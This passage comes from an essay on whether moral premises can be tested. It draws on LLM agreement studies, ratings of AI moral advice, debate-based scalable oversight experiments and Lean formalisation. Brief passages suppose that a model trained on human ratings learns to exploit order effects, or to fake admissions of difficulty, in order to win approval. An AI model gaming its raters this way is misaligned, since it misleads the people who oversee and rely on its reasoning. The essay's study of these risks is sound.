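Freivogel thinks these results are good news for reflective equilibrium, because they show more agreement than the critics predicted. Real people also start closer together than random points, and they can respond to one another's arguments. But a realistic moral question would involve a hundred sentences or more, which leaves far more room for different endpoints.

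The source of the agreement is a bigger problem for using coherence as a test. The model doesn't represent whether a sentence is true. Freivogel attributes the extra agreement to the preference for simple theories, and his other simulations support this. When systematicity had a weight of 0.55, 57 per cent of the final pairs were compatible, compared with only 23 per cent when it had a weight of 0.10 and faithfulness counted for more. Valuing simplicity more can therefore increase agreement whether or not the moral truth is simple.

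In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model and found less agreement. Their simulated people consider one case at a time. Each has a principle that consists of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a new case conflicts with the principle, a person can suppress the intuition, change the typical case, change the limit or come back to the case later. Their views tended to diverge, and could do so even when they shared many intuitions and began with the same principle.

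Part of this may come from the model's simplifying assumption that people never reopen a case they have settled, so an early choice limits all their later ones. But real philosophers have to make the same kinds of choices, and the method doesn't determine which they should make. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities agree, they do so partly because their members influence one another.

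Checking moral beliefs for coherence can still expose mistakes. If moral beliefs can be true or false, a person whose moral beliefs contradict one another has at least one false belief. But once they have removed the contradictions, they can't tell from coherence alone whether their remaining beliefs are true, because a coherent set of beliefs can still be false.

### What philosophers agree on

If people can't test moral premises directly, they might go by what experts think. The PhilPapers Survey is the best evidence about this. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it, and these are the shares who accepted or leaned towards some of the answers on ethics:

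| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which general theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Should one divert the trolley to save five? | Yes 63%, no 13% |
| Should one push the man off the bridge to save five? | No 56%, yes 22% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 48%, no 45% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18% |
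| Is abortion in the first three months permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% |

Consequentialists, who include utilitarians, judge acts by their outcomes. Deontologists think some duties hold even when breaking them would have better results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Some respondents chose more than one theory, but 25 per cent chose only virtue ethics, 21 per cent only consequentialism and 20 per cent only deontology.

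If exactly one of the three theories is correct, at least 63 per cent of these philosophers don't accept it. This shows that expertise in philosophy doesn't reliably lead people to the correct theory, though there may still be one. Philosophers aren't obviously getting closer to it over time either. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most views shifted by less than two percentage points on the organisers' measure. Consequentialism lost about four points and virtue ethics gained about four, but nobody knows whether this was progress.

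Philosophers agree more about some particular questions, such as capital punishment, than about general theories. People can likewise agree about theorems while disagreeing about what numbers are, and in the same survey no account of the foundations of mathematics got more than 21 per cent support. But mathematicians who disagree about foundations can still accept the same proof of a theorem, while philosophers who agree about capital punishment may share only the verdict.

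Even near-unanimity among philosophers would be hard to interpret. It would be good evidence if they had reached the same answer independently, from different starting points, but weak evidence if they had learned it from the same teachers or if people who found it absurd had left the subject. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and four-fifths of those who gave their gender were men.

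### When AI systems agree

Researchers could ask AI systems built by different companies the same moral question and see whether they agree. This seems like a way to get the independence that human experts lack.

Suppose nine systems each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. If the systems are independent and all say yes, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,000 to 1. If they provide only as much information as two independent votes, which is the figure that Han cites for nine leading models, the odds fall to about 5 to 1. (The 70 per cent is invented.)

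Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

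Models may share moral mistakes because companies train them on much of the same public text. If that text contains a common mistake, every model can learn it, and adding another model may only repeat it. Companies also use similar methods to teach models which answers people like. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were strongly correlated, at between 0.74 and 0.82, and lists shared training data, similar training methods and similar designs as explanations.

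Neither result proves that shared data is the cause. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who had never met might choose the same ones too. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer can be counted as making the same mistake. The forecasting figure probably exaggerates the problem, because an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction. But researchers found these patterns only because they had an answer key or knew what had happened. In ethics they would have neither, so if nine systems agreed, researchers could not tell whether the systems were right or had all made the same mistake.

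*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with a representative sample of US adults, using a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Companies' models differed from one another, but most gave more weight than the public did to the concerns that American liberals stress, and less to those that conservatives stress. More capable models were further from the public. This could be because better reasoners move towards liberal values, or because companies train all their models in similar ways. One suggestion in the paper is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty in moral dilemmas, and companies train models to be honest. The samples were small, but a larger study of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation was right.

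Agreement on verdicts can also hide disagreement about reasons. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often gave the same verdict as most people, but differed from them in how much they appealed to harm, respect, promises or justice. When two independent thinkers reach the same verdict for different reasons, the verdict gains extra support, much as a theorem does from a second, different proof. But a model may have learned the verdict from people and then produced a reason to go with it. If its reasons do guide its verdicts, it may disagree with people when the case changes.

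Developers could make agreement between AI systems more informative by training them on separate bodies of text, perhaps from societies that had little contact with each other. If the systems still agreed, shared training text would be a much less likely explanation. But all the texts would still have been written by humans, whose minds were shaped by the same evolutionary history.

### Whether evolution undermines moral intuitions

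That history is the basis of debunking arguments. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains the idea with an example inspired by Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

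Richard Joyce and Sharon Street argue that evolution shaped people's moral beliefs. Natural selection favoured people who cared for their children and cooperated with their neighbours, because those people had more descendants. It would have done so whether or not caring and cooperating were really good. If so, coherence among moral intuitions, or agreement about them, shows only that the same evolutionary pressures shaped them.

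One reply is that the argument proves too much, because evolution shaped all of people's mental abilities, including the ones they use to do set theory and to assess debunking arguments. Counting accurately helped our ancestors survive, which gives some reason to trust simple arithmetic, but correct beliefs about infinite sets gave them no such advantage. Clarke-Doane likewise denies that the origins of moral beliefs put them in a worse position than mathematical ones. The debunker also assumes that people ought to give up beliefs whose causes have nothing to do with the truth, so an argument against every kind of "ought" would undermine itself.

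This reply works best against arguments that target all values at once, but other debunking arguments target only some values. Dale and Saad mention Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not universal benevolence, since selection was unlikely to favour concern for distant strangers. Dale and Saad also mention Joshua Greene, who thinks deontological values have less justification than consequentialist ones. A utilitarian could use an argument like Greene's to dismiss the judgement that the sheriff must not frame an innocent man.

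Arguments of this kind come closest to testing a single premise, because psychologists can investigate where a judgement came from. If people condemned pushing the man off the bridge only because it involves touching him, most philosophers would trust the judgement less. But they would do so because they already think that touching makes no moral difference, and that is itself a moral judgement.

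Natural selection didn't shape AI directly, but AI has the same problem because it learns its moral views from people whom natural selection did shape. If a system abandoned those views, people would have to decide whether it had overcome their biases or become mistaken about morality, and they would have only their own evolved judgements to go by.

### If moral truth depends on reflection

All of this assumes that moral truths hold regardless of what people think. Street draws a different lesson from her argument and favours constructivism, the view that moral truths are whatever would result from applying a certain procedure, such as careful reflection, to the values people already have. About a fifth of the philosophers who answered a PhilPapers question on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards constructivism.

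On this view, the evolutionary origin of people's values no longer counts against those values. Dale and Saad compare morality to etiquette. Nobody thinks the history of table manners shows that people are wrong about which fork to use, because their attitudes settle which fork is correct. Similarly, evolution would have helped determine what is right rather than leading people away from it.

The three tests would also change. If moral truth for a person is whatever they would accept in reflective equilibrium, then anyone who reaches a coherent view in the right way is right. Agreement among philosophers would show that similar people reflect in similar ways. Training AI on human writing would become an advantage, because that writing is evidence of the attitudes that make moral claims true. But nine systems could still share a mistake about those attitudes, especially since people mostly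 write what they think now, which may differ from what they would think after long reflection.

Moral premises would then be partly testable. Researchers could ask an AI system to predict what people will think about eating meat after a month of reading and discussion, keep the prediction secret, and compare it with what those people conclude. A record of accurate predictions would give them some reason to consult the system about questions they haven't had time to consider. This approach fits Carlsmith's suggestion that good moral philosophy depends partly on contingent facts about humans.

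But such a test might not give the sheriff a single answer. The sheriff and the innocent man might reflect equally well and reach different conclusions, and constructivists would have to say whose reflection counts. Even one person's reflection might lead to different answers. In Freivogel's simulations, about 23 per cent of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium could lead to more than one, depending on how the computer broke ties. A computer can run the process again from the same starting point, but a person can't go back to their old beliefs and reflect again, so even if an AI system correctly predicted someone's conclusion, nobody could tell whether that person might just as easily have concluded the opposite.

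## Whether people can recognise moral reasoning better than their own

There is no outside test for moral premises, so people have to rely on judgement, and an AI system's moral judgement may one day be better than theirs. If people can recognise good moral reasoning that they could not have produced, they can still do part of what a proof checker does in mathematics. Bentham's Bulldog assumes that they can, and builds on this a ladder in which each generation of AI grades the next.

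### Why judging is often easier than producing

Reading a proof is usually easier than finding one, for the same reason that someone stuck on a crossword clue may recognise the answer as soon as a friend says it. They only have to check that the answer fits the clue, has the right number of letters and agrees with the words that cross it, instead of searching through thousands of words to find it.

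Readers can check only part of a moral argument. They can spot a contradiction, a factual mistake or an obvious objection that the author ignores. But if the argument depends on whether keeping a promise matters more than preventing some harm, they can only compare the author's weighting with their own, and they may find a wrong answer just as satisfying as the right one. If an AI system weighed such things better than its readers, they would think it was wrong wherever it had improved on their judgement.

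Readers rarely notice when an argument omits a consideration they have never thought of, although they may see its importance as soon as someone mentions it.

AI models also seem better at describing good moral reasoning than at producing it. In Zhu and Lazar's study, even a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, wrote criteria that covered 86 per cent of what the philosophers had listed. But its analyses of the dilemmas scored only about 54 per cent on the philosophers' criteria, and Claude Opus 4.6's scored 71. Part of the gap comes from the format, because an analysis has to be more selective than a list of criteria. A model, like a person, can also include weighing a promise against a harm in its criteria without being able to work out which matters more.

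### How people rate a model's moral advice

The first large studies used models that are now several generations old. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why some act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage and an undergraduate had written the other. The researchers chose the best answers from a class of 68 students but took GPT-4's first attempt every time.

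Before participants knew that a computer had written any of the passages, they agreed more with GPT-4 than with the student by an average margin of about two pairs, and found GPT-4 more intelligent by a margin of about three. They saw no clear difference in compassion. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80 per cent of participants correctly identified that passage more than half the time.

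Undergraduates set a fairly low standard. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that people who read quickly might struggle to accept an answer that Appiah had reached after long thought.

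One way to meet this objection is to ask better judges. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, recruited 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), as well as business students and members of the public. They used 20 dilemmas published in Appiah's column after GPT-4's release, and gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate. In direct comparisons with Appiah's advice, the public found GPT-4's more useful 60 per cent of the time, the business students 51 per cent and the experts 55.5 per cent.

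Only 11 experts made these comparisons, so the study's margin of error is wide, and experts in general might prefer GPT-4's advice anywhere from about a third to three-quarters of the time. It is therefore unlikely that experts would overwhelmingly prefer Appiah's advice, but the study can't show that they would prefer GPT-4's.

### What the ratings respond to

Current models could surely get ratings at least as good as these, but it is less clear what the ratings measure. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer than the students', and 70 per cent of participants said afterwards that the two sources differed in length and word choice. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the result to style. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which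 could explain part of its lead. Terwiesch, who worked on the comparison with clergy and academics, told Scientific American that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade people that the advice is good.

Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the advice. Meincke and colleagues divided 642 further participants into three groups, and these were the shares who preferred the human expert:

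| What participants saw | Preferred the human |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma, with a choice of adviser | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

The last two groups read the same advice, so the difference of about seven points comes from the labels.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found a similar bias in people who had to guess the source. Participants read answers to 60 scenarios, some written by people and some by two versions of GPT-3.5, and earned a small bonus for each correct guess. They guessed right 64 per cent of the time with the older version and 71 per cent with the newer one. They agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, whether or not they did. But in the most troubling dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, they agreed more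 with the newer model's answers than with people's. They tended to assume that a person had written the answers they liked.

### Whether experts can tell a philosopher from a model

If experts can recognise good philosophy, they might at least be able to tell a famous philosopher from a crude imitation. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues tested this with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They trained the model further on Daniel Dennett's works, then asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. Participants saw Dennett's answer to each question alongside four from the model and tried to identify his.

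Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answers from the model's 51 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected 80 per cent, and guessing would have succeeded 20 per cent of the time. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance.

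Recognising an author is a different skill from judging an argument, since an answer could be unlike Dennett's and better. But experts who chose the wrong answer took a weak model's text for the considered view of a philosopher they knew well. So people who know the subject can mistake text that merely sounds like good philosophy for the real thing.

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) followed philosophers' opinions of AI from 2023 to 2025. In blind review, AI-written texts eventually scored higher on several measures than the average for philosophers with doctorates and professors. Yet in interviews over the same period, the philosophers became more critical of AI, saying it lacked original insight. Knowing the source may have influenced what they said, but the scores may also have missed things they cared about, such as whether an author questions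 the premises.

### The biases of expert judges

Professional philosophers' moral judgements can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the case. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and non-philosophers pairs of moral cases in different orders, such as diverting a runaway trolley and pushing a man in front of it. People who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge both cases alike, and the order affected philosophers about as much as non-philosophers.

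The order also affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, according to which killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Philosophers who had judged the two cases alike had less reason to accept the doctrine.

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether answering too quickly or not being specialists could explain the philosophers' answers. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made that half wait 15 seconds before answering.

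Besides trolley cases, the participants considered a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other would have a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. On average each programme saves 200 people, and "200 will be saved" means the same here as "600 will die". But people tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths.

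The philosophers were as susceptible to wording and order as the other academics. Pausing to reflect did not make them less susceptible, and neither did already knowing the puzzles, having held a stable opinion on them, or claiming expertise on exactly these questions.

A later study was slightly more favourable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In separate analyses of each effect, only the framing in terms of lives saved or lost clearly affected the philosophers. Laypeople were also influenced by whether a question mentioned the people an act would save or the person it would kill. But this second result would not be statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and the overall difference between the groups could be due to chance. Horvath and Wiegmann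 add that nobody can tell by reflection alone which biases philosophers resist.

Researchers can partly correct for order effects by showing each order to half the judges and averaging the results. That stops the order from favouring one side, but it doesn't reveal which order led people to the better judgement. Also, if putting cases in a certain order makes philosophers more likely to accept a principle, a model trained on their ratings could learn to use that order because it earns higher ratings, without anyone intending it.

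### When the system changes the judge's mind

People are a weaker check on an AI system's moral reasoning if the system can change their opinions. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice influenced people's judgements even when they knew that a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

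More recent work suggests that this influence isn't unique to AI. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found that advice from AI shifted people's moral decisions about as much as advice from humans. When a human and an AI system gave conflicting advice, people went by what the advice said and how helpful it seemed. Both altruistic and selfish advice swayed people, so they were not simply following the better advice.

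Some people defer because they think AI reasons better than they do. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants who had disagreed with a reasoning model mentioned its logic and knowledge of ethics, and one agreed that the model knew more about morality than they did. Participants who had disagreed with a group of people talked more about their feelings, such as frustration. Still, those who had heard from an AI model did not generally treat it as the final authority.

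Influence of this kind could also make later ratings misleading. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, and warns that a model and its users may reinforce each other's views. If users adopt the model's opinions and then rate its next version, their approval will partly reflect opinions they got from the model.

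### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

Readers have trouble noticing what an argument leaves out, but a second AI system might point it out to them. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one, so that the system with the true answer would usually win.

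Khan and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models read a story that the judge could not see and argued for different answers to a question about it. They could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. When language models acted as judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate.

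In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. The judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

Both experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed them to count how often the judges were right. A debate about the sheriff would also be closer to the cases where results were mixed. One system would stress the deaths in the riot and the other the man's innocence, and the judge would already know about both. Debate could still expose a false claim about how riots start, or an unstated assumption such as completeness in the mere addition paradox. But once both sides agreed on the facts and the logic, the judge would have to weigh the deaths against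 the injustice without quotations from a story to help.

In the study by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters helped judges reach the right answer because the story contained better evidence for it. Nobody knows whether persuasiveness would also help in ethics, and it is hard to see how to find out. Debates on moral questions that people now consider settled, such as whether slavery is wrong, would not be a good test, because researchers can't hide the answer from judges as they can hide a story, so the judges would get it right without the debate.

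### How well people read AI-written mathematics

Mathematicians already have to judge AI work that most of them could not have produced. The Sociable reports that in an early round of First Proof, a test of ten research problems, AI systems confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts read them. Expert reading can therefore be an effective way to catch bad proofs, but it is unpleasant. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, called grading an AI system's solution "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

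In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reports on the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, and found no confirmed error in a main result that still stood. But the reports varied in depth, and three of the ten results had only one report each. Two reviewers disagreed about whether a proof about the volume of convex shapes was ready. One asked for minor changes, and the other asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check.

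An early report seemed to find an error in a proof about repeated quantum games. The proof used the probability of failing in a game, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from a PDF dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to be about success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the original page. Sienicki and Sienicki worked on that report and acknowledge that they are not independent of the reviews they assess.

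Readers also miss mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI tool for checking papers, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The papers' main conclusions survived revision. In another case, three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, found nothing wrong with a proof of a different conjecture, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it.

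People make mistakes even in the short part of the checking that a kernel leaves to them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents formal statements of theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal. After people had reviewed the statements, AI audits found mistakes in 11 of them. In another seven cases, the published theorem itself was false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The researchers checked the findings by hand and corrected their formal statements.

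These judges had missed mistakes, but they agreed that they were mistakes once someone pointed them out. Mathematicians can therefore rely on fallible readers, because once a reader or an AI tool finds a mistake, others will probably agree that it is one. Philosophers can rely on such readers to find contradictions and factual errors, but not to settle disputes about how much weight the innocent man deserves.

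### What ratings can stand in for

Judges' ratings can therefore replace some of what a proof checker does. Developers could use them to reward moral arguments that avoid contradictions, get the facts right and answer the obvious objections, especially if a second AI system helps the judges find flaws. Judges could also use these standards to discard many bad arguments, but not to choose between good arguments with conflicting conclusions.

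A high rating doesn't show that a conclusion is correct, as the checker's result does. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would copy their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. A system that always got top marks for its moral arguments might likewise have learned only what people find convincing. In mathematics, someone could expose the mistake about division by dividing 1 by one half, which gives 2.

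Ratings would also give a sceptic little reason to accept a disputed verdict. If most people rated an AI system's argument against eating meat highly, someone who thinks eating meat is permissible could reply that people were responding to how well the argument was presented.

Constructivists could give ratings more weight, but only if the raters had reflected carefully. In their first study, Meincke and colleagues discarded only answers given within 20 seconds of the dilemma appearing on screen.

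## Which working practices of mathematics could serve moral philosophy

Mathematicians rely on working habits as well as the proof checker. They agree on definitions before anyone has a proof to defend, and many now expect authors to be able to explain what an AI system has proved. Philosophers could copy such habits without a checker. They could test how useful each habit would be by trying it on a disputed claim, such as the claim that a painless death does not harm an animal.

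### An argument about painless death

The claim matters to anyone deciding whether to eat meat from animals that lived well and died without noticing. One argument for it goes like this:

1. An event harms an animal only if it causes the animal a bad experience.
2. A painless death causes the animal no bad experience.
3. Therefore, a painless death does not harm the animal.

The idea goes back to Epicurus, who thought death was nothing to fear because the dead feel nothing. It depends on a "felt" definition of harm, on which harming an animal means causing it a bad experience. On a rival "comparative" definition, an event harms an animal if the animal's life as a whole would have been better without it. Thomas Nagel similarly argued in 1970 that death is bad for people because of the life they lose.

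On the comparative definition, a painless death harms a healthy calf with good years ahead but not a caged hen whose remaining months would be mostly suffering.

Both definitions have awkward consequences. Suppose a vet gives a sleeping dog an injection that painlessly destroys its ability to enjoy anything. The dog never feels bad, so on the felt definition the vet has not harmed it, which few people would accept. The comparative definition counts the injection as harm, but it has trouble with other cases. A family that visits a shelter and decides not to adopt a dog may leave it worse off than it would have been, yet most people wouldn't say the family had harmed it. And if a second farmer would have killed the calf an hour later, the comparative definition implies that the first farmer hardly harmed it.

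Jeff McMahan thinks the badness of a death also depends on how closely memory, plans and desires connect the victim to its future. A calf that makes no plans would therefore lose less by dying than a person with equally good years ahead.

### A short statement apart from the derivation

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, recall that computer-assisted proofs too long to check by hand, such as that of the four colour theorem, were controversial at first. Mathematicians won acceptance for them partly by putting the computer's work into separate, clearly stated lemmas, so that readers could see what the computer was supposed to have established. The challenge files that Lean's developers recommend do the same for a whole theorem.

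A statement of the argument about painless death might look like this:

```
structure Death where
  ofAnimal : Prop  -- the victim is an animal, not a person
  feelsBad : Prop  -- the death causes the victim a bad experience
  ifKilled : Int   -- value of the victim's whole life if it dies now
  ifSpared : Int   -- value of that life if it does not

def FeltHarm (d : Death) : Prop := d.feelsBad
def ComparativeHarm (d : Death) : Prop := d.ifKilled < d.ifSpared

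theorem no_felt_harm (d : Death) (animal : d.ofAnimal)
    (painless : ¬ d.feelsBad) : ¬ FeltHarm d := painless

theorem comparative_harm (d : Death) (painless : ¬ d.feelsBad)
    (prospects : d.ifKilled < d.ifSpared) : ComparativeHarm d := prospects
```

Each proof is a single word, because it only repeats an assumption. But Lean warns that each theorem has an assumption its proof never uses. In the first theorem the unused assumption is `animal`, so the same argument would show that a painless death does not harm a person. Most people reject that conclusion, and anyone who accepts the argument only for animals has to add a premise about how people differ from animals. In the second theorem the unused assumption is `painless`. On the comparative definition, pain matters only through its effect on the value of the whole life.

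The short statement also lets readers see which premises are missing. Neither theorem is about what anyone may do, so concluding that painless slaughter is permissible requires a further premise, perhaps that an act is wrong only if it harms someone. Without the short statement, a reader could easily mistake the weaker result for the stronger one, as with OpenAI's corollary and Lech's conjecture.

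| Part of the argument | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|
| The conclusion follows from the premises | Yes |
| The argument works equally well for people | Yes |
| A death can be painless and still be a comparative harm | Yes |
| A particular way of killing causes no bad experience | No, but scientists can investigate it |
| The animal would have had a good life if spared | Only in part, since someone has to decide what makes its life good |
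| A future matters less to an animal that makes no plans | No |
| One of the definitions captures the kind of harm that matters morally | No |

In mathematics, people can read a short statement instead of the derivation, as they could with the Riemann proof. But if an AI system wrote 300 pages defending the felt definition, a reader who doubted premise 1 would need the arguments in those pages. A short statement would still help that reader find the relevant pages, and would make it harder for an author to change the meaning of "harm" partway through.

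### A shared library of definitions

Because Mathlib already defined the Riemann hypothesis, nobody could suspect Alpöge of choosing a convenient definition. A library of moral definitions could offer similar protection, but its entry for "harm" would have to contain several rival definitions, each with the cases it handles badly. Supporters of each definition could confirm that the entry describes their view fairly, even if they never agreed on which was right. Anyone who claimed to have shown that something is harmless would have to choose one of these definitions.

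Having AI write the whole library at once could be risky. After OpenAI's October release, some enthusiasts proposed formalizing all of mathematics as soon as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, share the goal but think that doing it badly would be worse than not doing it.

Avigad and colleagues give the example of a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. A team was already formalizing it when the company Math Inc. produced its own AI-written version in February. The team found that cleaning up the company's code wasn't worth the trouble, so they threw it away and wrote their own, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues argue that when nobody doubts a theorem, a formal version is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. They also fear that a huge, unusable library would discourage people from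 building a usable one.

A hastily written moral library could do more damage than a mathematical one, because its mistakes would be harder to notice. A wrong definition of a sporadic group could have stopped Axiom's proof, but a bad definition of "harm" might never cause a proof to fail. Every theorem about it would still compile, and people would notice the mistake only by thinking about cases like the sleeping dog.

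Meanwhile, AI systems could learn the library's definition of harm and repeat it to philosophers, who might take this as independent support. Klowden and Tao describe a similar problem in mathematics. Tao helped volunteers use AI search tools to record what mathematicians already knew about the open problems on a website. The tools then began to treat those records as authoritative, which made it harder to use them to find anything new.

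Klowden and Tao also mention that someone might tamper with Mathlib's definitions on purpose. People would have more reason to tamper with moral definitions, since an industry has an interest in how people define harm to animals, while few people would profit from a false definition of a mathematical group.

### Rechecking with independently built tools

Mathematicians trusted the Riemann proof partly because several separately written proof checkers had accepted it. A philosopher could check the theorems about painless death in both Lean and Isabelle, but would learn almost nothing, because the proofs are one word long and nobody doubts them.

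Rechecking the translation would be more useful. Two teams could independently formalize the same English argument and compare the results. One team might take "death" to mean the process of dying, and the other the state of being dead. Epicurus's point is most plausible for the state, whereas a slaughterhouse inspector would care about the process. If the versions differ, the author has to say which one they meant. The teams could discover such a difference without agreeing on any moral question.

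Two AI systems might be poor substitutes for two teams. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI-written and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another in what they cited as to the human proofs, and this held across different models. A shared style does little damage when a kernel checks every proof. But if two systems tend to read "harm" the same way, their translations may match and hide the ambiguity. At least one translation should therefore come from people, preferably people who reject the conclusion and have a reason to look for faults.

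This practice doesn't extend to the moral premises. Programmers can find out why two proof checkers give different results for the same file, but two careful people may disagree about premise 1 even though neither can point to a mistake the other has made.

### Digesting results

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides solving a problem into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians accept it and use it in their own work, and eventually it enters the textbooks in its best form. AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages, and Tao expects results to pile up before the later stages, which he calls "proof indigestion". He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting results, which includes explaining, refereeing and reworking them.

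He also suggests that to publish a result, authors should have to show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain should count as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. By this standard the Riemann proof is still incomplete, though DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have started writing a readable guide.

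Experts can digest a proof quickly when they want to. About a month after OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Dana Moshkovitz had studied it closely with the help of GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. The computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *Podcast about the Topic* that she probably understood the proof as well as anyone. She had already lectured on it twice and was about to give a two-hour version in Texas.

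In ethics, the rule about talks would mean that people could publish an AI system's moral argument only if they could defend it against new objections. An author like Eleanor, who gave up meat because an AI told her it was wrong, would have to learn the reasons before publishing.

Tao warns that writing can also be too smooth. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. Such traces would be even more useful in a moral argument, because no proof checker has verified the parts that look easy. If a defender of the felt definition admitted hesitating over the sleeping dog, readers would know to examine that case closely. But an AI system could learn to imitate such admissions, and readers could then no longer use them to find the difficult parts.

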